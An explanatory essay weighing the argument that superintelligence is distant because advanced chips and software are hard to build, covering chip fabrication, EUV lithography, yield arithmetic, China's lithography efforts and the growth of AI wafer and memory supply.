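# Is Superintelligence Far Off? The Argument from the Difficulty of Building AI Hardware and Software

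## What the feasibility claim says, and the terms it uses

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would outdo the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at drafting contracts and the best programmers at writing software. A program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and people often disagree by decades about when somebody will. The timing matters because some of those who expect superintelligence soon also expect humans to lose control of it.

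The feasibility claim is the common argument that superintelligence is far off because the hardware and software it needs are very hard to build. Advanced chips are extremely hard to make, and the software would need advances that present AI systems lack.

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the opposing view into three claims: within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems; this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task; and those machines will transform the world very soon after they arrive. By November 2026, the defence press was covering this view. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

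### The argument, premise by premise

People usually make the case for a long wait in passing. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence needs hardware of a certain power, in a certain quantity.
2. That hardware is very hard to make.
3. Superintelligence also needs software with abilities that present systems lack.
4. Software advances of that kind come slowly.
5. So superintelligence is far off, and the near-term risk from it is low.

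The argument has a hardware part and a software part, and either could support the conclusion alone. If the necessary chips cannot arrive before 2060, neither can superintelligence, even if the program is ready in 2030. Likewise, having the chips is not enough if no one knows what to run on them. An opponent therefore has to answer both parts. However, a software advance also lowers the hardware requirement in premise 1, because a better algorithm does the same job with less computation.

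That bar has no number attached, and the number matters a great deal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) write in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that manufacturing will be easy if human-level AI needs chips from about 100,000 silicon wafers, but that the investment becomes nearly impossible if it needs a billion wafers. Premise 2 is true in both cases, but in the first the hardware requirement does not cause any delay.

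Hard tasks are also not always slow. Chipmakers routinely do extremely hard things at scale because they have already learned how. To estimate how long a hard task will take, we need to know how much progress remains and how much the industry makes in a year. Premise 4 does mention pace, but it implicitly assumes that people will keep doing the research and that progress will continue at its past rate. If AI systems take over much of that work, the past rate is a poor guide.

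### Impossible, not soon, no concern now

The feasibility claim can mean that nobody can build superintelligence, that nobody will build it soon, or that nobody needs to worry about it now. These conclusions need different premises.

The difficulties listed above could make superintelligence very hard and slow to build without making it impossible. To prove it impossible, someone would have to show that it needs more hardware capacity than any physical machine could supply, or that no possible program could have some necessary ability. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended a thesis of the second kind, that consciousness is not computable, but it would bear on superintelligence only if superintelligence had to be conscious. A proof would also have to cover every possible design. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that declared spaceflight impossible because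 a rocket has nothing to push against in a vacuum. The editorial writers had Newton's laws right but didn't think of expelled propellant.

The standard reply to the claim that superintelligence is impossible is that the human brain, a physical object, already does things far beyond present AI. A safety researcher who is sceptical about language models (the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots) makes this reply in a comment under Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He argues that if brains work by algorithms, then running those algorithms on chips would allow speed-ups and scale-ups that amount to superintelligence. Another commenter answers that working out what the brain does might be incredibly difficult, just as nobody is close to mind-reading, though it should also be possible in theory. This is a fair reason to doubt that superintelligence will come soon,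 but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

The numbered premises are meant to support the conclusion "not soon" once someone fills in the quantities and the rates. A person can accept that conclusion and still think AI is a very big deal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that human-level AI is possible and likely, and they think even their demanding version of it is "rather likely by 2100", but they dispute that it will arrive by 2043.

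Even if superintelligence is not coming soon, concluding that it is no concern now requires at least two more premises. Preparing for it must take less time than the wait, and the weaker systems that arrive earlier must not be dangerous themselves. Cal Newport argues for the conclusion by analogy, saying he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that cloned dinosaurs are close. The safety researcher in his comments replies that people routinely plan twenty years ahead for retirement and infrastructure, and that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, talks about fences would be sensible. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A wait of twenty years, or an even chance of one, is no reason to ignore something grave. Only a much longer and more certain wait would be, and most people who argue from difficulty don't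 try to establish one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show that someone can hold one of the last two conclusions without the other. They put the chance of their milestone by 2043 below one percent, and in the same essay agree that AI poses a potential existential threat "worth worrying about today". Other people conclude "no concern now" without relying on a date. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that its dominance of the debate does harm. A better forecast would not obviously answer that complaint. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts for different reasons that safety debates should depend on whether runaway self-improvement is near.

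### Who argues what

Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a doctorate in applied physics, multiply the probabilities of ten uncertain steps and get 0.4%. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that digital computation is close to its physical limits. A month later, he said he thinks AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) should write more than 90% of code and text (Dettmers, 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that present AI will come close to human level, according to AkitaOnRails' *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon* (2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held that networks trained on examples reason unreliably outside the range of those examples. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, says that nobody has explained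 how to get from today's systems to superintelligence.

Not all of these people expect a wait of many decades. The safety researcher who disagreed with Newport says that some sceptics about language models, including LeCun, still guess that superintelligence is plausible, or even likely, within twenty years.

On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Dan Fu, who works on the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, responds to the hardware pessimists. According to his employer's summary, large training runs often use only about 20% of what their chips could do, which leaves plenty of room for improvement before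 reaching the hardware's limits (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025).

### The vocabulary

*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the tasks people can do. Such a system could do accounts, write legal letters and learn to use an unfamiliar scheduling program. Definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as plumbing.

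*Transformative AGI* is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, including the cost of robot bodies and a share of the training cost. A machine that could do every job in a hotel for $200 an hour would be AGI but not transformative AGI, because the hotel could hire people for less.

A *superintelligence* is a single system that could, for example, give better medical advice than the best doctor alive, better tax advice than the best tax lawyer and better car repair advice than the best mechanic. Some authors require more. For Genewein and colleagues, the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

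*Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used. People count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a decimal point. Adding up the prices of 21 items on a receipt takes 20 FLOP. FLOP per second measures how fast a computer calculates. Because the totals in AI are enormous, forecasters talk in *orders of magnitude*, each a factor of ten. Driving at 50 kilometres an hour is one order of magnitude faster than walking at 5, and flying in a small aircraft at 500 is two orders of magnitude faster than walking.

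*Training* is the calculation that produces a model, and *inference* is the calculation that runs it. Training is like a doctor's time in medical school, and inference is like the ten minutes the doctor spends with each patient. Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute for either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more compute on intermediate steps before they answer, which is like giving the doctor an hour with each patient.

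*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so doubling either one doubles it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

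### How the finish line moves the date

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, best stated as a probability for each date. Two people's timelines can differ by decades even if they agree about nearly everything that will happen.

Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a machine that can do any desk job a person can do, at a cost of $25,000 per hour of work. The machine would meet the DeepMind definition of AGI, so a forecast of AGI for 2030 would be right. To qualify as transformative AGI, its cost would still have to fall a thousandfold, even leaving robots aside. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, the wait would be about five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years.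 At that rate, without better algorithms, the wait would be more than twenty-two years, and transformative AGI would not arrive until the 2050s.

How much AI costs matters a good deal for the economy but much less for some kinds of danger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a catastrophic feat doesn't have to be cheap if a system needs to perform it only once. Their low probability is for AI doing the world's work in bulk by 2043, which is different from the probability of dangerous AI by then.

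Milestones can also fall well short of AGI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their forecast for 2027 is for a harder milestone, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is still a lower bar than "much better than the best humans". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the new evidence behind the forecast is about automating AI research, and that people dispute the step from there to expert-level performance in other fields because it may depend on data from outside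 AI research.

### Where the distance starts

The AI systems that developers would be starting from have also improved. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Genewein and colleagues list other feats, including translating a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks, and finding and confirming nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. When Newport wrote his essay, he could say that the best coding models struggled to get much past basic demonstrations. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group METR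 that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. These abilities are uneven. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found leading systems failing to count the objects in a picture, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

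## How an advanced chip is made, and what makes it hard

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, and the wires between them. Chip factories, called fabs, make many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and saw them apart near the end. The names of process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology, such as "10-nanometre", once gave the size of a real feature on the chip but have long been little more than labels. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the length a fingernail grows in one second.

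Even the chips that the industry already sells are very hard to make. Chris Auth, who leads development of Intel's manufacturing processes, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a wafer on Intel's upcoming 14A node goes through about 2,000 steps (*What will computer chips look like in 2045?*, 2026). Each step has to give the same result on thousands of wafers a week.

### One wafer's way through the fab

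Most of those steps are part of a cycle that the fab repeats dozens of times. A machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the *resist*, on top. Lithography projects a pattern of light onto the resist, a chemical bath washes away the parts that the light has changed, and a reactive gas etches the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Then the fab strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer, measures it and starts on the next layer. Each layer has to line up with the one before to within a couple of nanometres.

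The first layers form the transistors. To make them, the fab also has to *dope* the silicon, firing atoms of elements such as boron or phosphorus into chosen places to change how well it conducts there. The fab then builds more than a dozen levels of wiring on top. For each level, it etches trenches into an insulating film, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat, because an uneven wafer would put the next exposure out of focus.

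According to Auth, Intel looks for defects by scanning wafers with measuring tools along the line and by running electrical tests at the end to find which chips fail. Engineers then slice through a failed spot and examine the cross-section under an electron microscope. If they can see which layers the defect lies between, they have a good idea of which steps could have caused it. They correct the step and move on to the next defect.

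Working pieces of silicon, called dies, must still be packaged together to make an AI chip. The research group Epoch AI describes the finished package as having two main components: *logic dies*, which calculate, and *high-bandwidth memory*, which stores data and feeds it to them. The memory comes in stacks of several dies. The logic and memory sit side by side on an *interposer*, usually another slice of silicon, which carries thousands of very fine wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight memory stacks in this way. If attaching each of those ten parts worked 99% of the time, about one package in ten would still fail, wasting good dies and expensive memory.

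The whole process is slow. Epoch AI, in its model of chip supply, allows five months from starting a memory wafer to having a finished AI chip. The delay also makes it harder to learn what works, because an engineer who changes an early step may wait weeks for the electrical test that shows whether the change helped.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

Lithography sets the limit on how small the features can be. The usual formula for the smallest line a machine can print is

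smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the *numerical aperture* measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus, and k is a number, at best about 0.3 in practice, that depends on the resist and on tricks with the pattern. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35, and print lines of just under 40 nanometres. To go finer, a fab can split one layer's pattern over two, three or four rounds of printing and etching. This *multipatterning* works, but it adds steps, and every extra round has to line up with the others.

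EUV lithography cuts the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. No lamp gives off such light in useful amounts, so the machine makes it from tin. A nozzle shoots out about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each thinner than a hair. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A second, far stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off light at the right wavelength. A curved mirror collects the light, and a flow of hydrogen keeps tin from settling on the mirror.

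Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to keep its whole path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten or eleven reflections, 2 or 3% is left. One of these reflections is off the *mask*, a mirror that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. Other mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist, and then the machine moves the wafer and exposes the next patch.

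Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Each weighs about 180 tons and sells for about $250 million, and ASML worked on the technology for almost twenty years before chipmakers began using it commercially in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

The newer High-NA machines use the same light but increase the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula, the smallest line shrinks from about 13 nanometres to 8, so a fab can print in one exposure some layers that would otherwise need several. But the wider optics have to shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, so each exposure covers only half the area. Standard machines print up to 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which is why a logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres. On a High-NA machine, a die of that size would need two exposures that join without a visible seam.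 Whether the machines are worth their price depends on a company's alternatives, and Patel reports that they pay off for Intel but not for its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

### The arithmetic of yield

Suppose a chip works only if all 2,000 steps go right, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The yield, or the probability that the chip works, is then p²⁰⁰⁰.

If p is 0.99, so that each step fails once in a hundred times, the yield is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two working chips in a billion. If p is 0.999, the yield is about 13.5%, and if p is 0.9999, it is about 82%. Cutting the failures per step from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 therefore gives six times as many good chips from the same machines and number of wafers. To reach a yield of 90%, each step can fail only once in about 19,000 times.

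This shows why small errors matter so much in a long process, but the steps of a real process don't succeed or fail as wholes. Particles and flaws mostly land at scattered points on the wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one than a small die. In the simplest realistic model, the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Yield then falls exponentially as dies get bigger, as Epoch AI points out. With one fatal defect per ten square centimetres, a phone-sized die of 100 square millimetres has a yield of 90%, and an AI die of 850 square millimetres has a yield of 43%.

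Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have made its dies smaller to improve yield. Its 2025 chip had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip has two of about 400, probably because Huawei now relies more on a Chinese fab with a less mature process. At the defect rate above, the change would raise the yield of each die from 51% to 67%. At three times that rate, it would more than double the yield, from 14% to 30%.

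Real yields differ from the simple formula in other ways. Defects tend to cluster, and ten defects on one die ruin only that die. A common formula that allows for clustering raises the estimated yield from 43% to about 49%. Designers also build in spares. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks on the die but needs only 132 of them to work, so many dies with a defect can still be sold. The fab can often fix a lithography error by stripping the resist and exposing the wafer again before etching. But the simple formula assumes that defects are independent, so it doesn't account for a machine that drifts out of adjustment and spoils every die on a wafer, or on a hundred wafers, before anyone notices.

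### Few firms, and one that slipped

Chipmaking is widespread, and about two-thirds of chips still come from technology that went on sale before 2005, according to *The Endless Chip War* (2026), an interview with Kumar, who has worked in the chip industry and studied it for more than two decades. But *Intel on the Brink of Death*, by the analysts Patel, Doug and Xie (2024), reported that TSMC was the only company making leading chips in high volume, and that its Arizona fabs had less than a fifth of the capacity it had in Taiwan on the nodes then in use. The analysts estimated that Intel would need $36.5 billion for fab equipment over three years, even on a much reduced plan, and another $15–20 billion or more for buildings and other costs. Few companies can spend that much, especially before they know whether the yield will be good enough.

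Intel had been the leader itself, and was first to market with several of the transistor designs that everyone now uses. It planned to bring its 10-nanometre process into volume production in 2016. Patel and colleagues write that it tried to make several changes at once. It shrank the features so far that DUV machines needed quadruple patterning, four rounds for a single layer, replaced copper with cobalt in some of the wiring, and put electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, where they save space but can easily short-circuit. The yield was bad, and Intel took three years to fix it. By the time it shipped 10-nanometre products in volume, TSMC had sold more than half a million wafers of its 7-nanometre process, a rough equivalent, and was already sending customers samples of the next node.

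The episode shows that even a company with Intel's money, staff and decades of experience can fail to solve such problems on schedule. But it is weak evidence that progress will stall across the whole industry. TSMC chose a less ambitious process for 2016 and delivered it on time, so customers could still buy better chips each year from some manufacturer. Other companies can also avoid some of Intel's mistakes. Patel and colleagues put much of the blame on its management, which let office politics override technical decisions and, for several years, cut staff.

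Fewer companies could take over now than could then. If TSMC had a three-year delay today, Intel and Samsung would have to fill the gap, and neither could do it quickly. Intel's recovery has taken time. At the end of 2024, Patel and colleagues thought Intel's 14A process had a good chance of beating TSMC's latest process around 2027. In the interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2026, he still described 14A as two or three years off, though Auth said it had already been in development for more than three years.

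### China without ASML's machines

China has stronger reasons than any other country to build an advanced chip industry from scratch, and its progress gives some idea of how long that takes. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, and US export controls restrict its access to other equipment.

In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine that filled nearly an entire factory floor. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah, the machine could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, as TechSpot reported. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* singles out another problem, the optics, which ASML gets from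 the German company Zeiss and which China has struggled to copy.

In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a different prototype, which was only a light source, with an output of just over 15 watts. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), and is now working towards 1,000 watts, according to Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026). Each patch of resist needs a fixed dose of light, so an exposure takes about seventeen times as long at 15 watts as at 250, and a machine that expensive has to print quickly to pay for itself. Langdao Silex expects to need three to five years to commercialise the source. Even then, the source would be only one part of a lithography machine, as Tom's Hardware's *China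 startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China's announcements of progress may be partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. The Shenzhen insiders gave a much earlier date, 2030, and they know more about the machine. But they were talking about a first working chip, and a viable machine has to produce good wafers day after day. ASML needed many years to get from a first working chip to a viable machine.

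In the meantime China makes do with DUV, as Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said at a press roundtable (*Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware*, 2026). China started producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). But the flagship machine of the Chinese suppliers that Huawei funds uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

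With multipatterning, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about half of TSMC's density until at least 2030. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Since Nvidia's chips are also much faster, the total computing power of Huawei's chips comes to less than 4% of that of Nvidia's. Huawei's tightest constraint this year is high-bandwidth memory rather than lithography, and only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use such memory from Chinese makers.

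In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and used that to estimate how many chips could run inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so on that uncertainty alone the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

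These figures reflect both the difficulty of the work and the effect of the export controls. TSMC doesn't know how to build an EUV machine either. It buys them from ASML, which buys the mirrors from Zeiss. China is trying to do within one country what the rest of the industry does through trade among many, so quick progress would be surprising.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's yearly output, measured in total computing power, is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and at that pace it grows 25-fold in less than three years. So a country without the industry's most important machine is making about as much AI computing power as the leader made a few years ago. That doesn't mean China will catch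 up in three years, because Nvidia is advancing too. But if superintelligence needs only slightly more hardware than exists today, such a lag would delay it by years rather than decades, and only in China.

### What the difficulty can delay

Most of the difficulty lies in getting a process to work for the first time. Once engineers have tracked down the defects and tuned the steps, the fab can repeat them, and a chip that took years to develop can be made by the million. A company that wants another million has to find machines, buildings and staff, which may well be slow, but it doesn't have to invent the process again. The difficulty of chipmaking therefore explains why so few firms do it and why newcomers need so long. It is much weaker evidence of how long superintelligence will take, unless superintelligence needs chips that are far better or far more numerous than today's.

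A wafer has room for about sixty logic dies of the maximum size. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 contains two of these dies, Nvidia needs about 200,000 wafers for them at a perfect yield, and about 460,000 at the 43% yield calculated above. Both figures are well above the 100,000 wafers that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered easy, but at either rate Nvidia would take more than two thousand years to use the billion wafers that they considered nearly impossible.

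If superintelligence needs much better chips, the history of chipmaking supports a longer wait. New kinds of transistor reach the market slowly, even when everyone agrees that they are coming. One planned design stacks transistors to save space, and Patel says that these take a decade to ship. An argument for delay would deserve to be taken seriously if it identified a particular improvement of this sort and showed why nothing else would do, but the difficulty of making today's chips doesn't show that any such improvement is needed.

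Even if today's chips are good enough, the difficulty of making them could still matter, because a war over Taiwan or a disaster there could stop most of the world's leading-edge production. Patel and colleagues thought that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades. That is probably too pessimistic if ASML and its suppliers were unharmed and Intel's fabs were still running, but replacing TSMC would certainly take years. Meanwhile, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and developers could keep improving the software that runs on them.

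## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

If superintelligence needs many more chips of the kind that fabs already make, the wait depends on how fast the industry can multiply its output. The computing power that chipmakers add in a year is a product of three factors:

new AI compute = leading-edge wafers made × share of them used for AI × performance per wafer

Leading-edge wafers are made on the newest few process nodes, which chipmakers label 5 nanometres and below. New compute triples if any one of the three factors triples, or if all three grow by 44%.

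Dwarkesh Patel says that AI compute has grown threefold a year for a decade, but the pace has been slower lately. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. The total capacity of installed chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

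### What has driven the growth

The number of wafers grows slowest. Epoch AI estimates that the world supply of leading-edge wafers for 2025's chips was 3.2–3.5 million, or about 280,000 a month, and that TSMC made around 90% of them. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* reports that by the end of 2026 TSMC wants to raise its 3-nanometre output from 150,000 wafers a month to 180,000, and its 2-nanometre output to 100,000, from almost nothing a year earlier. If this added about 130,000 wafers a month to the 280,000, output would rise by almost half in a year and three-quarters, or about 1.25-fold a year. This figure is rough, partly because TSMC gets some of its new 3-nanometre capacity by converting older lines.

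AI's share of wafers has grown faster than total wafer output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. But Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) cites a projection that wafer shipments for AI chips will rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. If total output grew 1.25-fold a year over that period, AI's share would have grown about 1.45-fold a year.

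The remaining factor is performance per wafer, which nobody reports directly. New compute has recently grown 2.5-fold a year and AI wafers 1.8-fold, which implies that performance per wafer grew about 1.4-fold. However, the wafer figure also covers 2023, when new compute grew sixfold. Over the whole period, new compute grew about 3.1-fold a year, which implies 1.7-fold growth in performance per wafer. A reasonable middle value is 1.5. The gain comes from both better designs and smaller transistors, and it arrives in jumps. For example, between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes with Google, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because more of them were a newer model.

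### How long one doubling lasts

If new compute is to keep tripling every year while performance per wafer rises 1.5-fold a year, the number of wafers used for AI has to double every year (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). Doubling fab output once would sustain this growth for one year. It would sustain it for eleven months if performance per wafer rose only 1.4-fold a year, and for fifteen months if it rose 1.7-fold.

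Pushkar Ranade, Intel's chief technology officer, thinks today's tools would allow leading-edge chip production to about double, but it is not quite clear whether he meant Intel's production or the whole industry's. Patel's introduction to the interview applies the figure to Intel, which could only double its leading-edge production with the world's present stock of tools. But according to 龙's *2045年的芯片长什么样？*, a Chinese account of the same interview, Patel asked whether the world had enough tools to make ten times as many leading-edge wafers, and Ranade answered that about twice as many was possible, but not ten times. Since that question is about the whole industry, his answer probably was too. If he meant only Intel, the figure matters much less, because Intel makes so few of these wafers for AI.

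The supply of AI chips can keep growing for longer if AI takes a rising share of leading-edge wafers. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, counting the processors and network chips that work alongside AI chips. AI's share of all leading-edge wafers is lower, perhaps a quarter, because much of the older capacity goes to other products. If AI companies could raise that share to 80%, they would have 3.2 times as many wafers without any new fab.

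| | New compute triples every year | New compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary growth in AI wafers | 2-fold a year | 1.67-fold a year |
| Time bought by doubling wafer output | 12 months | 16 months |
| Time bought by raising AI's share from 25% to 80% | 20 months | 27 months |
| Both together | 32 months | 43 months |

From the end of 2026, the industry could keep tripling its output of compute until sometime in 2029, or keep up its present, slower pace until the middle of 2030. Both dates depend on guesses. If AI's share could not go above 50%, for example, each would be about eight to eleven months earlier.

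Giving more wafers to AI chips leaves fewer for other products. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. For 2027, they modelled AI taking 86% of 3-nanometre wafers, with almost none left for phones and PCs. Some phone makers were already planning to move to 2-nanometre chips, but they will have to compete with AI companies for those too.

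### Tools and buildings

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that chips would probably remain scarce for years, as Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*. Samsung and Intel could not make up the shortage, because Samsung had expanded too slowly and Intel had postponed much of its building. Wei said "Dream on" to predictions that Samsung might catch up with TSMC in ten years.

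The first obstacle is space in cleanrooms, the nearly dust-free halls that a fab needs before it can install any machines. Chiam and colleagues thought that TSMC would not have enough of this space to meet demand for two years from March 2026. In the meantime, TSMC has been running its lines beyond their rated capacity and moving some steps to other fabs.

Tools are the second obstacle. ASML delivers fewer than 100 EUV machines a year, which TSMC, Intel and the memory makers have to share. Ranade said all other kinds of tools were also in very short supply, and that a fab cannot simply swap in a different machine once it has settled on a process. A tool ordered now takes about 18 months to arrive, so it would not be in use until 2028. A company that also needs a new building would have to wait until near the end of the decade.

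The present shortage mostly reflects how much demand chipmakers expected a few years ago, and these long delays don't mean that the work has become harder. TSMC's yearly investment did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years into the AI boom. Ranade told Patel that Intel would have invested more about a year earlier if it had known what it knows now. Chipmakers have reason to be cautious, because about 80% of a fab's costs are fixed and an idle fab loses money quickly. They now expect much more demand. TSMC has raised its planned investment for 2026 to $60–64 billion, according to 龙. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that Intel would also spend more on new capacity, and that some of its customers were considering buying shares in the company to secure a supply of chips. Most of the wafers from this spending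 will arrive in 2028 or later.

### Memory

Memory may well run short before logic does. In 2025 the four big AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so AI chip production can't grow much by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the supplier SK Hynix, including their EUV machines.

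Suppliers can convert lines that make ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers to make high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the generation that arrived in 2026. They calculated that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. At three to four times the area per bit, the same wafers would produce only enough high-bandwidth memory to meet 20–27% of that demand. They forecast a smaller fall in sales, of 10–15%.

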